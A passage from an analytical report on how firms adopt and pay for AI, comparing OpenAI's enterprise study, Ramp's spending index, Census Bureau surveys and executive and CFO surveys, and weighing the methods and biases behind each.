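Chatterji and colleagues then separated these characteristics using regressions, which estimate how the chance of adopting changes with one characteristic, such as revenue, when others, such as industry, stay the same. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The differences were slightly larger, at 7.2 and 11.3 points, when the researchers ranked each company within its own industry,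 so large companies were not ahead merely because they belong to industries that adopt more.

These differences are large relative to the share of adopters in the sample, which is 3.4% (417 companies). That share is not an adoption rate, because the researchers matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to public companies and then used only a random sample of the matches, to limit how much they disclosed about OpenAI's business. The sampling also shrinks the percentage-point differences, which would have been roughly twice as large if the researchers had included twice as many adopters.

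Adoption was linked to past spending as well as size. The researchers added up each company's selling, general and administrative costs, which cover things like management, marketing and training, up to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They reduced older spending by 20% a year. Companies with twice as much of this accumulated spending per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt. For research and development spending, the difference was about 0.3 points.

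When the researchers excluded technology companies and others in research-heavy industries, the estimate for administrative spending halved and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for research spending was small but remained significant.

Companies with twice the revenue per employee were also slightly more likely to adopt, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on which other characteristics the researchers took into account. Companies with more buildings and machinery per employee tended to adopt less, but this difference almost disappeared among companies in the same narrowly defined industry. The characteristics in the main regressions, including industry, explain at most 11% of the variation in adoption.

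#### Who the non-adopters are

A non-adopter in this study is a public company that the researchers could not match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account, but it may well use AI. A bank that has given Copilot to its whole staff, or a software company that spends millions of dollars on Claude, counts as a non-adopter. If such companies are large and valuable, they raise the non-adopters' averages, which makes the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters smaller than the gap between companies that use AI and those that do not.

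Excluding some OpenAI customers could have the opposite effect. The study removed companies without ChatGPT Enterprise that had bought another OpenAI product, such as ChatGPT Business, which keeps known customers from counting as non-adopters. But if smaller companies tend to choose ChatGPT Business, the study leaves out many of the smaller firms that pay OpenAI, and part of the difference in size reflects which plan companies buy.

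The comparison also shows correlation, not causation. Because the researchers measured past spending in 2021, a later purchase of ChatGPT Enterprise cannot have caused it. But good management could lead a company both to invest in its organisation and to try AI early, in which case the investment itself might have no effect on whether it adopts AI early. OpenAI's sales staff may also have approached large companies first.

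The results also cannot be extended to small firms, because even the median non-adopter has 424 employees, while 95% of US firms have fewer than 50. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that size could matter more, less or differently among private companies and start-ups.

### How heavily adopters use it

Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. In the study's regression, a company with twice as many employees as another had about 37% fewer output tokens per employee. Its total use was still about 26% higher because it had twice the staff.

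The gap comes mainly from the share of employees who use the product. When the number of employees doubled, the share active in a given week fell by two or three percentage points, but active users at large and small companies sent about the same number of messages. This may be because large companies buy seats for only some departments. The study counts employees and active users but not seats, so it cannot show how many paid seats go unused, which is the main uncertainty about Copilot.

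Chatterji and colleagues also divided the adopters into heavy and light users by output tokens per employee. The heavy users tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee, even compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. The light users looked much more like non-adopters. The usage and financial data cover the same period, so profitable companies may simply be more willing to pay for AI and encourage staff to use it. The link to revenue was also not statistically significant in a regression with more controls.

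### Use by job and seniority

Engineers and other technical staff are a minority of ChatGPT Enterprise users, making up about 11% of weekly active users at the average organisation six months after adoption. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, finance and marketing staff about 5% each, and sales staff 4%. The remaining two-thirds or so had other kinds of job or no usable job title in the records.

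Managers and directors were the largest identified seniority group, at about 24% of active users. Ordinary professional staff made up 15%, senior specialists 14%, executives 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%.

These figures do not measure what share of each group uses ChatGPT, because the researchers did not know how many people each organisation employed in each job. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 active users, of whom 110 are engineers and 90 are executives. If it employs 1,100 engineers and 100 executives, 10% of the engineers use ChatGPT, compared with 90% of the executives, even though engineers are the larger group of users.

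The ranking is different when use is measured by number of messages. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users. This measure counts every message equally, so a trainee who asks for ten small corrections appears to use ChatGPT more than a director who asks for one long analysis of a contract.

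Junior staff are often the heaviest users of ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employer that pays by the seat may see less use than it expected if it gives the first seats to senior managers.

### What staff use it for

In a given week, more than half of active users had ChatGPT help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical work with software or data systems. Many also used it to draft messages, look up facts, or do research, planning, legal work or financial analysis. A user could be counted in several categories, and most of the tasks were common in every industry.

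Messages were concentrated in fewer categories than users were. Writing, technical work and drafting messages accounted for large shares of the total, while many people used ChatGPT for legal questions and market research but sent few messages in each category. Many messages fell outside the 12 biggest categories. Microsoft's study of Copilot also found that working on text was one of the main uses, but the two studies categorize messages differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

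Engineers were especially likely to ask ChatGPT for help with faulty code, finance staff with accounts and tax, and sales and marketing staff with selling. Executives used it relatively more for overviews of a topic, facts and figures, and legal or financial questions. People in every type of job used it for writing and communication, tasks for which Microsoft and Google also sell their bundled assistants.

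## The Ramp AI Index: what card and invoice payments show

Firms use Ramp's software to pay card charges and bills, so its records can show the same firm's payments to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each know what customers buy from them, but not what those customers buy from competitors. In October 2026, 56.8% of the US firms in Ramp's sample paid for AI. Anthropic had the most customers, at 44.8% of firms, followed by OpenAI at 40.6%. About 1% of firms accounted for most of the spending.

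### How Ramp identifies AI payments

Ramp (2025) started the index with anonymised records from more than 30,000 businesses. The sample grew to about 50,000 by early 2026, over 70,000 by June and over 85,000 by the autumn. The records include card payments, invoices and bank transfers.

After a purchase, the customer uploads the receipt or bill. Ramp's software extracts the text and uses the seller's name and the line items to decide whether the customer bought an AI product or service. The line items help when a seller sells many products, since one bill from a software company may include both an AI product and ordinary licences. Ramp also uses software to predict each firm's industry, and estimates its size from revenue and employee data.

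The results describe Ramp's customers, but people often quote them as if they described all US firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces 14 of Ramp's data series that the bank has added to its public economic database. The article gives the share paying for AI as "more than half of all businesses". Ramp uses similar wording in its own monthly reports.

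### The change of method in June 2026

In June 2026 Ramp began publishing AI spending per employee, while continuing to count the firms that pay. It also changed how it tracks payments to particular AI companies, to capture more of what large organisations pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so figures for those two companies from before and after the change are not comparable.

The change in method affects when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put Anthropic at 34.4% of firms and OpenAI at 32.3% in April. In the first results under the new method, Anthropic was at 41% in May, up 2.5 percentage points from April, and OpenAI was at 39.5%, down 0.1 points. Subtracting those changes gives revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so under the new method OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May.

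The revision added about seven percentage points to OpenAI's April figure and four to Anthropic's, so the old method had missed more of OpenAI's customers. The share of firms paying for any AI barely changed. For September 2025, it was 43.9% under the old method and 43.8% in the current data. Ramp had apparently already counted the newly identified customers as AI buyers, without detecting that they paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

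### The share of firms that pay each company

The table combines figures from Ramp's monthly reports and online dashboard. The earliest come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the latest come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

| Month | Method | Any AI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 44.8% | 14.3% | 35.8% |
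| January 2026 | Old | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | Old | 50.4% | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | Old | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 | New | Not known | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | New | 55.2% | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | New | 55.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | New | 56.8% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The revised figures show a much smaller spring decline in OpenAI's customers than the old ones suggested. Ramp's *Business spend signals* reports that between January and July Anthropic gained 21.8 percentage points and OpenAI lost 1.4, which left Anthropic 3.8 points ahead. Anthropic was at 43.5% in July, which implies that its share had doubled from about 21.7% in January, while OpenAI's had slipped from about 41.1% to 39.7%.

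Anthropic's growth has since slowed. It gained about 11 points between January and March by the old count, but less than four between May and October by the new one. SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models and appears on Ramp's dashboard as xAI, grew fastest in October, when its share rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 0.3% in September. But some firms use Chinese and other open-weight models through routers, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that at most 3.6% of businesses pay for open-weight models this way.

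Separate data from Okta, which makes software for signing in to workplace applications, supports the timing of Anthropic's rise. Among Okta's customers, Anthropic passed OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. Anthropic had fewer than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users, though Microsoft 365's user count includes people who use the office suite without Copilot.

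When Anthropic first took the lead, Ramp warned against assuming the lead would last. Claude had frequent outages, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply. Firms could also switch between the two very easily.

### Sector, size and investors

AI adoption varies much more by industry than by size of firm. The figures below are for September 2026.

| Group of firms | Share paying for AI |
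|---|---|
| Information (includes software and publishing) | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Healthcare | 42.5% |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% |
| Large firms, all industries | 65.7% |
| Medium-sized firms, all industries | 62.5% |
| Small firms, all industries | 50.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom industries is 47 points, compared with 16 between large and small firms. Some industries near the middle are catching up. Manufacturing gained eight points between Ramp's spring and summer reports, and construction and healthcare each gained about seven.

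According to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, the best single predictor of whether a firm pays for AI is who funds it. In March 2026, 80% of firms with venture capital paid for AI, compared with 64% of those with private equity investors and 45% of the rest. The difference held in every industry Ramp tracks. In construction, for example, 77% of firms with venture capital paid for AI.

Ramp suggests that venture capitalists choose founders who already use AI, and then encourage its use through instructions from the top and deals covering all their portfolio companies. If the choice of founders matters most, the firms would have bought AI anyway. The percentages don't show which explanation matters more.

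Firms with venture capital also moved to Anthropic early. In March, when OpenAI still led overall, 66% of them paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Anthropic led in information (63% to 54%), finance (52% to 46%) and professional services (47% to 44%), and OpenAI in every other sector. Ramp predicted that the other sectors would follow.

### Spending per employee

Ramp divides each firm's monthly AI spending by its number of employees. It leaves out firms that pay nothing and gives the median for all paying firms, for the top 10% and for the top 1%.

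| Firms paying for AI | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |
| Median of the top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Median of the top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 |

At October's rates, a typical firm with 100 employees would spend $1,632 a month on AI, while one in the top 1% would spend about $1 million. The typical firm's spending would cover $20 seats for 81 employees, or 20 such seats and about $1,200 of tokens.

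*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) defined heavy adopters as the third of firms that spent most per employee in their first three months of buying AI. Even these firms spent fairly little, about $30 per employee per month. Small firms were less likely than large ones to buy AI, but those that did used it more intensively.

Ramp's first estimates of spending by the top 1% of firms are unreliable because the group is small and some transactions reach Ramp late. In September, Ramp reported that these firms' spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune (2026) reported the drop and quoted Kharazian calling the new data a "crack in the AI thesis". Ramp's dashboard now gives $8,568 for August, which is 19% above the first estimate and higher than the July figure reported in September. Unless Ramp has also raised its July figure by a similar amount, spending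 did not fall. October's figure of $10,200 is also a first estimate.

Kharazian says that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Ramp can measure this only for its own customers, so the finding presumably applies to them. If about 48,000 firms in the sample pay for AI, the top 1% is about 480 firms. Most of these are backed by venture capital and work in technology, finance or technical services, so a fall in start-up funding could affect many of them at once.

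The firms that spend most per employee may not be the ones that spend most in total. A start-up with five employees and a $50,000 monthly bill spends $10,000 per employee. A bank with 20,000 employees and a $2 million monthly bill spends $100 per employee, though its total bill is 40 times as large. Ramp calls both groups of top spenders "the top 1%" and does not say how many firms are in both.

For all the firms together, AI made up 5.8% of spending in September, not counting payroll.

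### What the money buys

When Ramp changed its method in June, it said it would divide spending into subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs, but the announcement gave no percentages. Less direct evidence comes from November 2025, when Ramp wrote that the "vast majority" of business spending on model developers went to API use rather than chat subscriptions. API use included both models that firms built into their own products and models they used for coding.

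Since November 2026, Ramp has also broken down AI spending by department. Engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, although the amount was below its summer peak. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks these departments may be running customer service chatbots, which can often use cheaper models.

The split by department shows who used the AI but not how the firm paid. If an engineer has a $100 subscription to a coding agent and spends another $300 through the API, all $400 counts as engineering. The 72% is therefore consistent with Ramp's earlier statement about API use but does not confirm it.

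Ramp has more detailed data on token use and spending from customers that connect their AI accounts to a separate Ramp product for managing token costs. These firms are not representative of all Ramp customers. In the week ending 23 October, they used 37.1% more tokens than in the same week a month earlier but spent only 8.9% more, so the average price per token fell by about 21%. Anthropic received 60.5% of their token spending and OpenAI 35.1%.

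Anthropic's lead is therefore much larger in dollars than in customers, at least among these firms, but its size changes quickly. A month earlier the shares were 51.3% and 44.2%. Combined with the growth in total spending, those figures imply that Anthropic's token sales rose 28% between the two weeks and OpenAI's fell 14%. But Kharazian reports growth of 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI for October as a whole, so a single week is too short to judge which company is gaining.

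### Customers that pay both companies

Many firms buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp wrote that "about 79% of Anthropic's customers also pay for OpenAI". Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead*, a widely read report on the January data, reversed this, stating that about 79% of OpenAI users also paid for Anthropic.

The Axios version, that 79% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic, is impossible. In January, 35.9% of firms paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic, so even if every Anthropic customer had also paid OpenAI, they would have made up only 54% of OpenAI's customers.

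Ramp's version is consistent with the numbers, since 79% of 19.5% is 15.4% of firms, close to the 16% that Ramp gave for firms paying both. Those firms made up about 43% of OpenAI's customers.

In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of firms that used either company used both. This is a percentage of the two companies' combined customers, so it can't be compared directly with the 79%. But if it describes April, it can be used to calculate the overlap for that month. The two companies' April shares add up to 66.7%, which counts firms twice if they paid both. Dividing 66.7% by 1.52 gives the share that paid at least one, 43.9%, and 52% of that is the share that paid both, 22.8%.

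| Old method | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms paying both | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| Firms paying OpenAI but not Anthropic | 20.5% | 9.5% |
| Firms paying Anthropic but not OpenAI | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Anthropic's customers who also pay OpenAI | 79% | 66% |
| OpenAI's customers who also pay Anthropic | 43% | 71% |

In February, Ramp concluded from the January data that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier. About 4% of each company's business customers were leaving each month, and Ramp argued that OpenAI's rate would have been higher if firms were switching. The April figures only partly fit that explanation, because the share of firms paying only Anthropic rose by 7.5 points, about as much as the share paying both companies, which rose by 7.4.

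Some of the firms that pay only Anthropic are new to AI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* cites Ramp data showing that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by first-time buyers. Other firms may have left a competitor. Ramp reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company, but it didn't define switching or say how many had left OpenAI. The old method also missed some payments to OpenAI, so some firms that seemed to pay only Anthropic probably paid both.

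Ramp repeated the 52% figure in its summer report, but the overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers is probably higher now. In October 2026, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's. The overlap is higher still if some firms that pay for AI buy from neither company.

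### Biases in the data

Ramp's customers are more likely than other firms to buy AI, so the index's adoption rate is too high as an estimate for the whole country. Many are young technology companies, and choosing Ramp is a sign of interest in new software. When Ramp launched the index, it called this "a fair criticism" but said the rate might still be too low because it leaves out free tools and employees' personal accounts.

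That reply is reasonable for an estimate of how many firms use AI, but much weaker for an estimate of how many pay for it, since a firm whose staff use only free accounts is correctly counted as not paying. Free accounts do affect comparisons between AI companies. As Axios pointed out, ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot among consumers, so including free use would raise OpenAI's figure more than Anthropic's.

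Ramp's own figures give some idea of how much its mix of customers affects the rate. In March, 50.4% of all firms in the sample paid for AI, compared with 45% of those without venture capital or private equity, so leaving out firms with such investors would lower the rate by only about five points. In September, the rate for small firms was about six points below the overall rate. Neither difference explains much of the gap with the Census Bureau's 18%. But firms that use Ramp may also be keener on technology than other firms of the same industry and size, and breaking down Ramp's data cannot correct for that.

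Bundled assistants, by contrast, push Ramp's rate down. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts Google because many firms get Gemini with Workspace. Its table of AI companies omits Microsoft, although a firm with 1,000 Copilot seats pays $30,000 a month for them at list price. Ramp might still count that firm as an AI buyer if its invoice lists Copilot separately, but the payment doesn't add to the share of any company in the table. The table therefore shows Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and the other developers that Ramp tracks, but doesn't compare it with Microsoft.

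A firm that replaces a chat subscription with a bundled assistant can look as if it has stopped using AI. In 2025, Kharazian said in The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* that more companies were cancelling subscriptions such as ChatGPT while API spending kept rising. The article suggests that some customers may have been moving to free options, such as Gemini in Workspace.

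Purchases through cloud providers are also hard to identify. If a firm uses Claude through Amazon, Ramp's software may recognise the purchase as AI when the uploaded invoice names the model, but not when it shows only a total for cloud services. This affects measured spending more than the number of customers, because the firm still counts as an Anthropic customer if one team has a $20 subscription. The missed spending could be large, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud providers.

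Objecting to the index after Anthropic took the lead in April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's large business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments, but the June revision raised OpenAI's share by seven points, which suggests that OpenAI was partly right that its business customers were undercounted. A large company that uses Ramp for staff expenses and another system for its biggest contracts could still make payments to OpenAI that don't appear in Ramp's data.

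The adoption rate also counts all paying firms equally, though their payments differ widely. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* put the average AI contract at $530,000 in 2025, up from $39,000 in 2023, including contracts with companies that don't develop models. A firm that cancels its only subscription, at $20, lowers the adoption rate as much as a firm that cancels its only contract, at $530,000.

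## Large and small firms in government surveys

Ramp counts only its own customers, while statistical agencies and central banks survey samples of firms chosen to represent a whole country. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 24.6% of firms used AI in early autumn 2026, less than half Ramp's rate, and that large firms were much more likely to use it than small ones. These surveys are the best evidence on small firms, but most record only whether a firm uses AI, not whether it pays for it.

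### The Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, which the Census Bureau divides into six panels. Every two weeks the Bureau sends the survey to one panel of about 200,000, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks, for a year. The survey covers employers of all sizes except farms, so it leaves out self-employed people with no staff.

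About 10% of businesses responded during the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau was collecting extra data on AI, according to a poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Bureau's working paper. That was still about 117,000 businesses, enough to make random error in the national rate of AI use very small. The bigger risk is that keen AI users are more or less willing than other firms to fill in a survey, which would make the rate too high or too low.

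The Bureau has asked businesses about AI since autumn 2023. For the first two years, the question covered the previous two weeks and read "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November 2025 the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

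The change in wording raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17% almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording rather than to a sudden rise in adoption. European data support that explanation. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales.

The new wording is closer to what most people mean by a firm using AI, but figures from before and after the change are not comparable, so nobody can use the series to measure growth from 2023 to 2026. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that an economist who works on the survey opposed the change for this reason. Ramp supported the change and disagreed with critics who see office uses of AI as weaker than uses in production.

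Under the new wording, the rate has risen from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The surveys also ask firms to predict their own use of AI, and the predictions have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). In April 2026, firms' answers implied a rate of about 22% by the autumn, slightly below the actual rate.

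### Use by size of firm

In October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. The rate was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Willison (2026) calculated these figures from Census data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Each figure is an average of six surveys covering 12 weeks, so it lags behind the national rate when use is rising.

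Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that roughly one in five of the smallest firms were using AI in August, and that the rate rose steadily with firm size. The Census researchers had earlier called the pattern J-shaped, which suggests that the very smallest firms were then slightly more likely to use AI than those just above them in size.

Large firms are so few that even if every firm with at least 250 employees used AI, the national rate would rise by only about half a percentage point.

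Small firms have recently started to adopt AI faster. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The national rate of AI use was 19.8% at the end of that period and rose by almost five points over the next five months. Firms with 50 or more employees are 5% of the total, so even a 20-point jump among them would have added one point. Most of the increase must have come from firms with fewer than 50 employees.

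### How far AI spreads within a firm

A firm that answers yes to the Census question may use very little AI. In the winter of 2025–26 the Bureau also asked about AI use in 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Since 18% of all firms used AI in at least one function, only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more.

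Firms using AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing, which helps to explain why so few firms reported using AI in response to the old question about goods and services.

The researchers also asked what workers did with generative AI. Writing or editing was the most common task, at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). About 65% of firms used it for three or fewer tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini can all do these tasks, so the answers don't show which product a firm has.

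Firm size and industry together make a large difference to AI use. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used AI in a business function. Firms that reported better commercial performance also tended to use AI more broadly, but this does not show that AI improved their performance.

Two thirds of firms using AI used it only to help with work that people still do, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

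### Why Ramp's rate is so much higher

Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) compares its own adoption rate for March 2026, 50.4%, with a government estimate of 18.9%. Several factors may contribute to the difference of 31.5 percentage points, some widening it and others narrowing it.

The size of Ramp's customers raises its rate by about five points. If firms with fewer than 25 employees had made up 95% of the sample, the overall rate in September would have been about 51% instead of 55.9%.

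The mix of industries cannot explain much of the rest of the gap, which is also large within industries. The spring figures below are for March in Ramp's data and early May in the Census Bureau's. The healthcare figures are for September and early October.

| Industry | Ramp: pays for AI | Census: uses AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or information, spring | 77% | 39.7% | 37 |
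| Finance, spring | 68% | 33.9% | 34 |
| Retail, spring | 44% | 14% | 30 |
| Healthcare, autumn | 42.5% | 27.6% | 15 |

Large firms show a similar gap. In September, 65.7% of Ramp's customers with at least 100 employees paid for AI, compared with Census rates of 33.5% to 40.7% for firms of that size.

Ramp's customers also tend to be keener on technology than similar firms, which raises its rate by an unknown amount.

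The Census question lowers the government's figure. The rate was 18% when the Bureau asked about business functions and 23% when it asked about workers' tasks, so wording accounts for at least five percentage points. The question also covers only two weeks, so it excludes a firm that pays for a monthly subscription but did not use it in that period, whereas Ramp would count that firm.

The wording of a survey question could greatly change the measured rate of AI use. In a survey coordinated by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied this ratio to the US production rate in early 2025, about 7%, and predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. Only half as many reported using it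 in response to the new Census question. The Fed's economists suggest that a list of technologies reminds people of uses that a general question misses. But the prediction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that American firms divide their AI use between production and other work as European firms do.

The Census figure can also be too low because the person who answers the survey overlooks some uses of AI, such as a chatbot that the accounts team uses or AI inside other software. There is no good estimate of how many uses respondents miss.

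The Census Bureau measures whether firms use AI, while Ramp measures whether they pay for it. The Census Bureau therefore counts firms that use only free tools or an assistant included in their office suite, and Ramp generally doesn't. If both had studied the same firms and recorded everything correctly, the Census rate should have been higher than Ramp's, apart from the effect of firms that paid for AI but didn't use it. The other causes therefore have to explain more than the 31.5-point gap.

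Adjusting for firm size and using the question about tasks would close about ten points of the gap. The rest probably comes mainly from Ramp's unusual customers and from AI use that the survey misses. The gap in healthcare is only half as large as in the other industries, which suggests that the customers matter a good deal, because a poorly worded question would presumably reduce the rate in every industry.

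Neither number is a good estimate of the share of all US firms that pay for AI. Ramp's is almost certainly too high. The Census figure includes firms that pay nothing, but it may also miss some that do pay.

### What executives report

Central banks that survey senior executives find much higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69% of firms used AI. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

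The executives ticked the technologies their business "currently" used on a list that included text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counted as a user if its executive ticked at least one. Only 41% ticked text generation with large language models, the technology behind most of the products that businesses buy from OpenAI and Anthropic.

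The American part of the study uses a panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which gets about 1,000 responses a month. The bank recruits executives by telephone, checks who they are and does not pay them. These checks matter because many people who take paid online surveys for executives are impostors. About 70% of the panel's respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who should know what their firms have bought.

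The headline "69% of firms" is misleading because three of the four surveys weight firms by employment. The American figure of 78% is therefore fairly compared with the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rates, which were 32% for business functions and 41% for workers' tasks.

The Census Bureau's figures for the United States don't support the St. Louis Fed's claim that weighting explains much of the difference between the executive survey and the Census. Weighting by employment raised the Census rate by 14 points, but the executives' rate was 60 points above the unweighted Census rate. The list of technologies, the choice of respondents and the sample must explain most of the difference, and the published results don't separate their effects.

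#### The Bank of England's panel

The study's British data come from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which gets about 2,500 responses a month from firms with at least ten employees. The median firm it recruits has about 100 employees. The share of firms using AI, again weighted by employment, rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in the winter of 2025–26. By industry, it ranged from 58% in hotels and restaurants to 87% in professional and scientific services.

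Larger British firms are more likely to use AI, but the difference is smaller than in the American data. Yotzov and colleagues found that a firm with ten times as many employees as another was about seven percentage points more likely to use it. Among firms in the same industry with similar productivity, wages and ages, the difference was about 11 points. In the American Census data, firms with 250 or more employees are 17 points more likely to use AI than those with 20 to 49.

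The panel does not cover the smallest British businesses. Eurostat's survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, although applying the same limit to the Census data barely changes the US rate.

#### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys can separate direct purchases from bundled assistants. The Census Bureau asks about functions and tasks, and the central banks and Eurostat ask about kinds of technology. A firm with 200 Copilot seats, one that spends $50,000 a month on Claude and one whose staff use free ChatGPT accounts could all give the same answers.

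The main Census question and the executives' list don't cover payment either. The Census supplement came closer, with questions about training, workflow changes and investment in new technology, but a firm can invest in new technology without buying a model or an assistant.

### How small businesses buy

A small business rarely has a procurement department, so the owner or a manager usually chooses an AI plan and pays for it by card. The large contracts that dominate AI companies' announcements are with bigger customers. For example, the median public company that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees.

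A firm with ten employees can get AI in several ways. The table gives the monthly cost of each and shows whether a firm using it would count as an AI user in the Census survey or as a paying customer in Ramp's index. It assumes that the staff used AI in the past two weeks, that the person answering the survey knows this, and that the firm is a Ramp customer.

| How the firm gets AI | Cost per month | Census | Ramp |
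|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seats on Anthropic's Team plan | $200 | Yes | Yes |
| Two $20 personal plans on the company card | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| The same two plans on the owner's own card | $40 | Yes | Only if the owner claims the money back |
| Free accounts | $0 | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Google Workspace Business Standard | $140, including the suite | Yes | Probably not |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $235, including the suite | Yes | Only if the invoice identifies Copilot |

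Personal plans are one reason it is hard to tell how many of Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers are businesses.

### Paid and free use in the CFO survey

The most useful survey on what smaller firms pay comes from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, none of which sells AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used responses from nearly 750 chief financial officers and other senior finance executives, most from late 2025. The researchers asked how much each firm had spent on AI in 2025 and expected to spend in 2026.

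The survey counts any firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, including many that most people would call medium-sized. The median firm in the whole sample has 118 employees, so the survey reveals little about a shop with five staff.

Fewer than half of the small firms had invested in AI by 2025, but most planned to do so in 2026.

| Expected AI spending in 2026 | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
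| Nothing | 17% | 6% |
| $1 to $5,000 | 22% | 3% |
| $5,001 to $20,000 | 18% | 5% |
| $20,001 to $100,000 | 28% | 19% |
| More than $100,000 | 15% | 67% |

The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 over the year, which would buy 52 seats at $20 a month. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000. Small firms spent somewhat more per employee, as they do in Ramp's data.

In a smaller follow-up survey with 183 responses, small firms expected 64% of their AI spending to go to subscriptions, services and training, compared with 55% for large firms. Large firms put more into hardware and building or customising their own systems.

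Among firms of all sizes that had not invested in 2025, 42% considered the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it. Only 18% said it was too expensive.

The survey shows which firms pay for AI, but not which ones rely on free tools. Baslandze and colleagues asked every firm about the effects of AI, including firms that spent nothing on it, because those firms might use free products or AI inside other software. They did not ask whether those firms did. The 17% of small firms that planned to spend nothing in 2026 could therefore include both heavy users of free ChatGPT accounts and firms that use no AI.

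### Copilot Business

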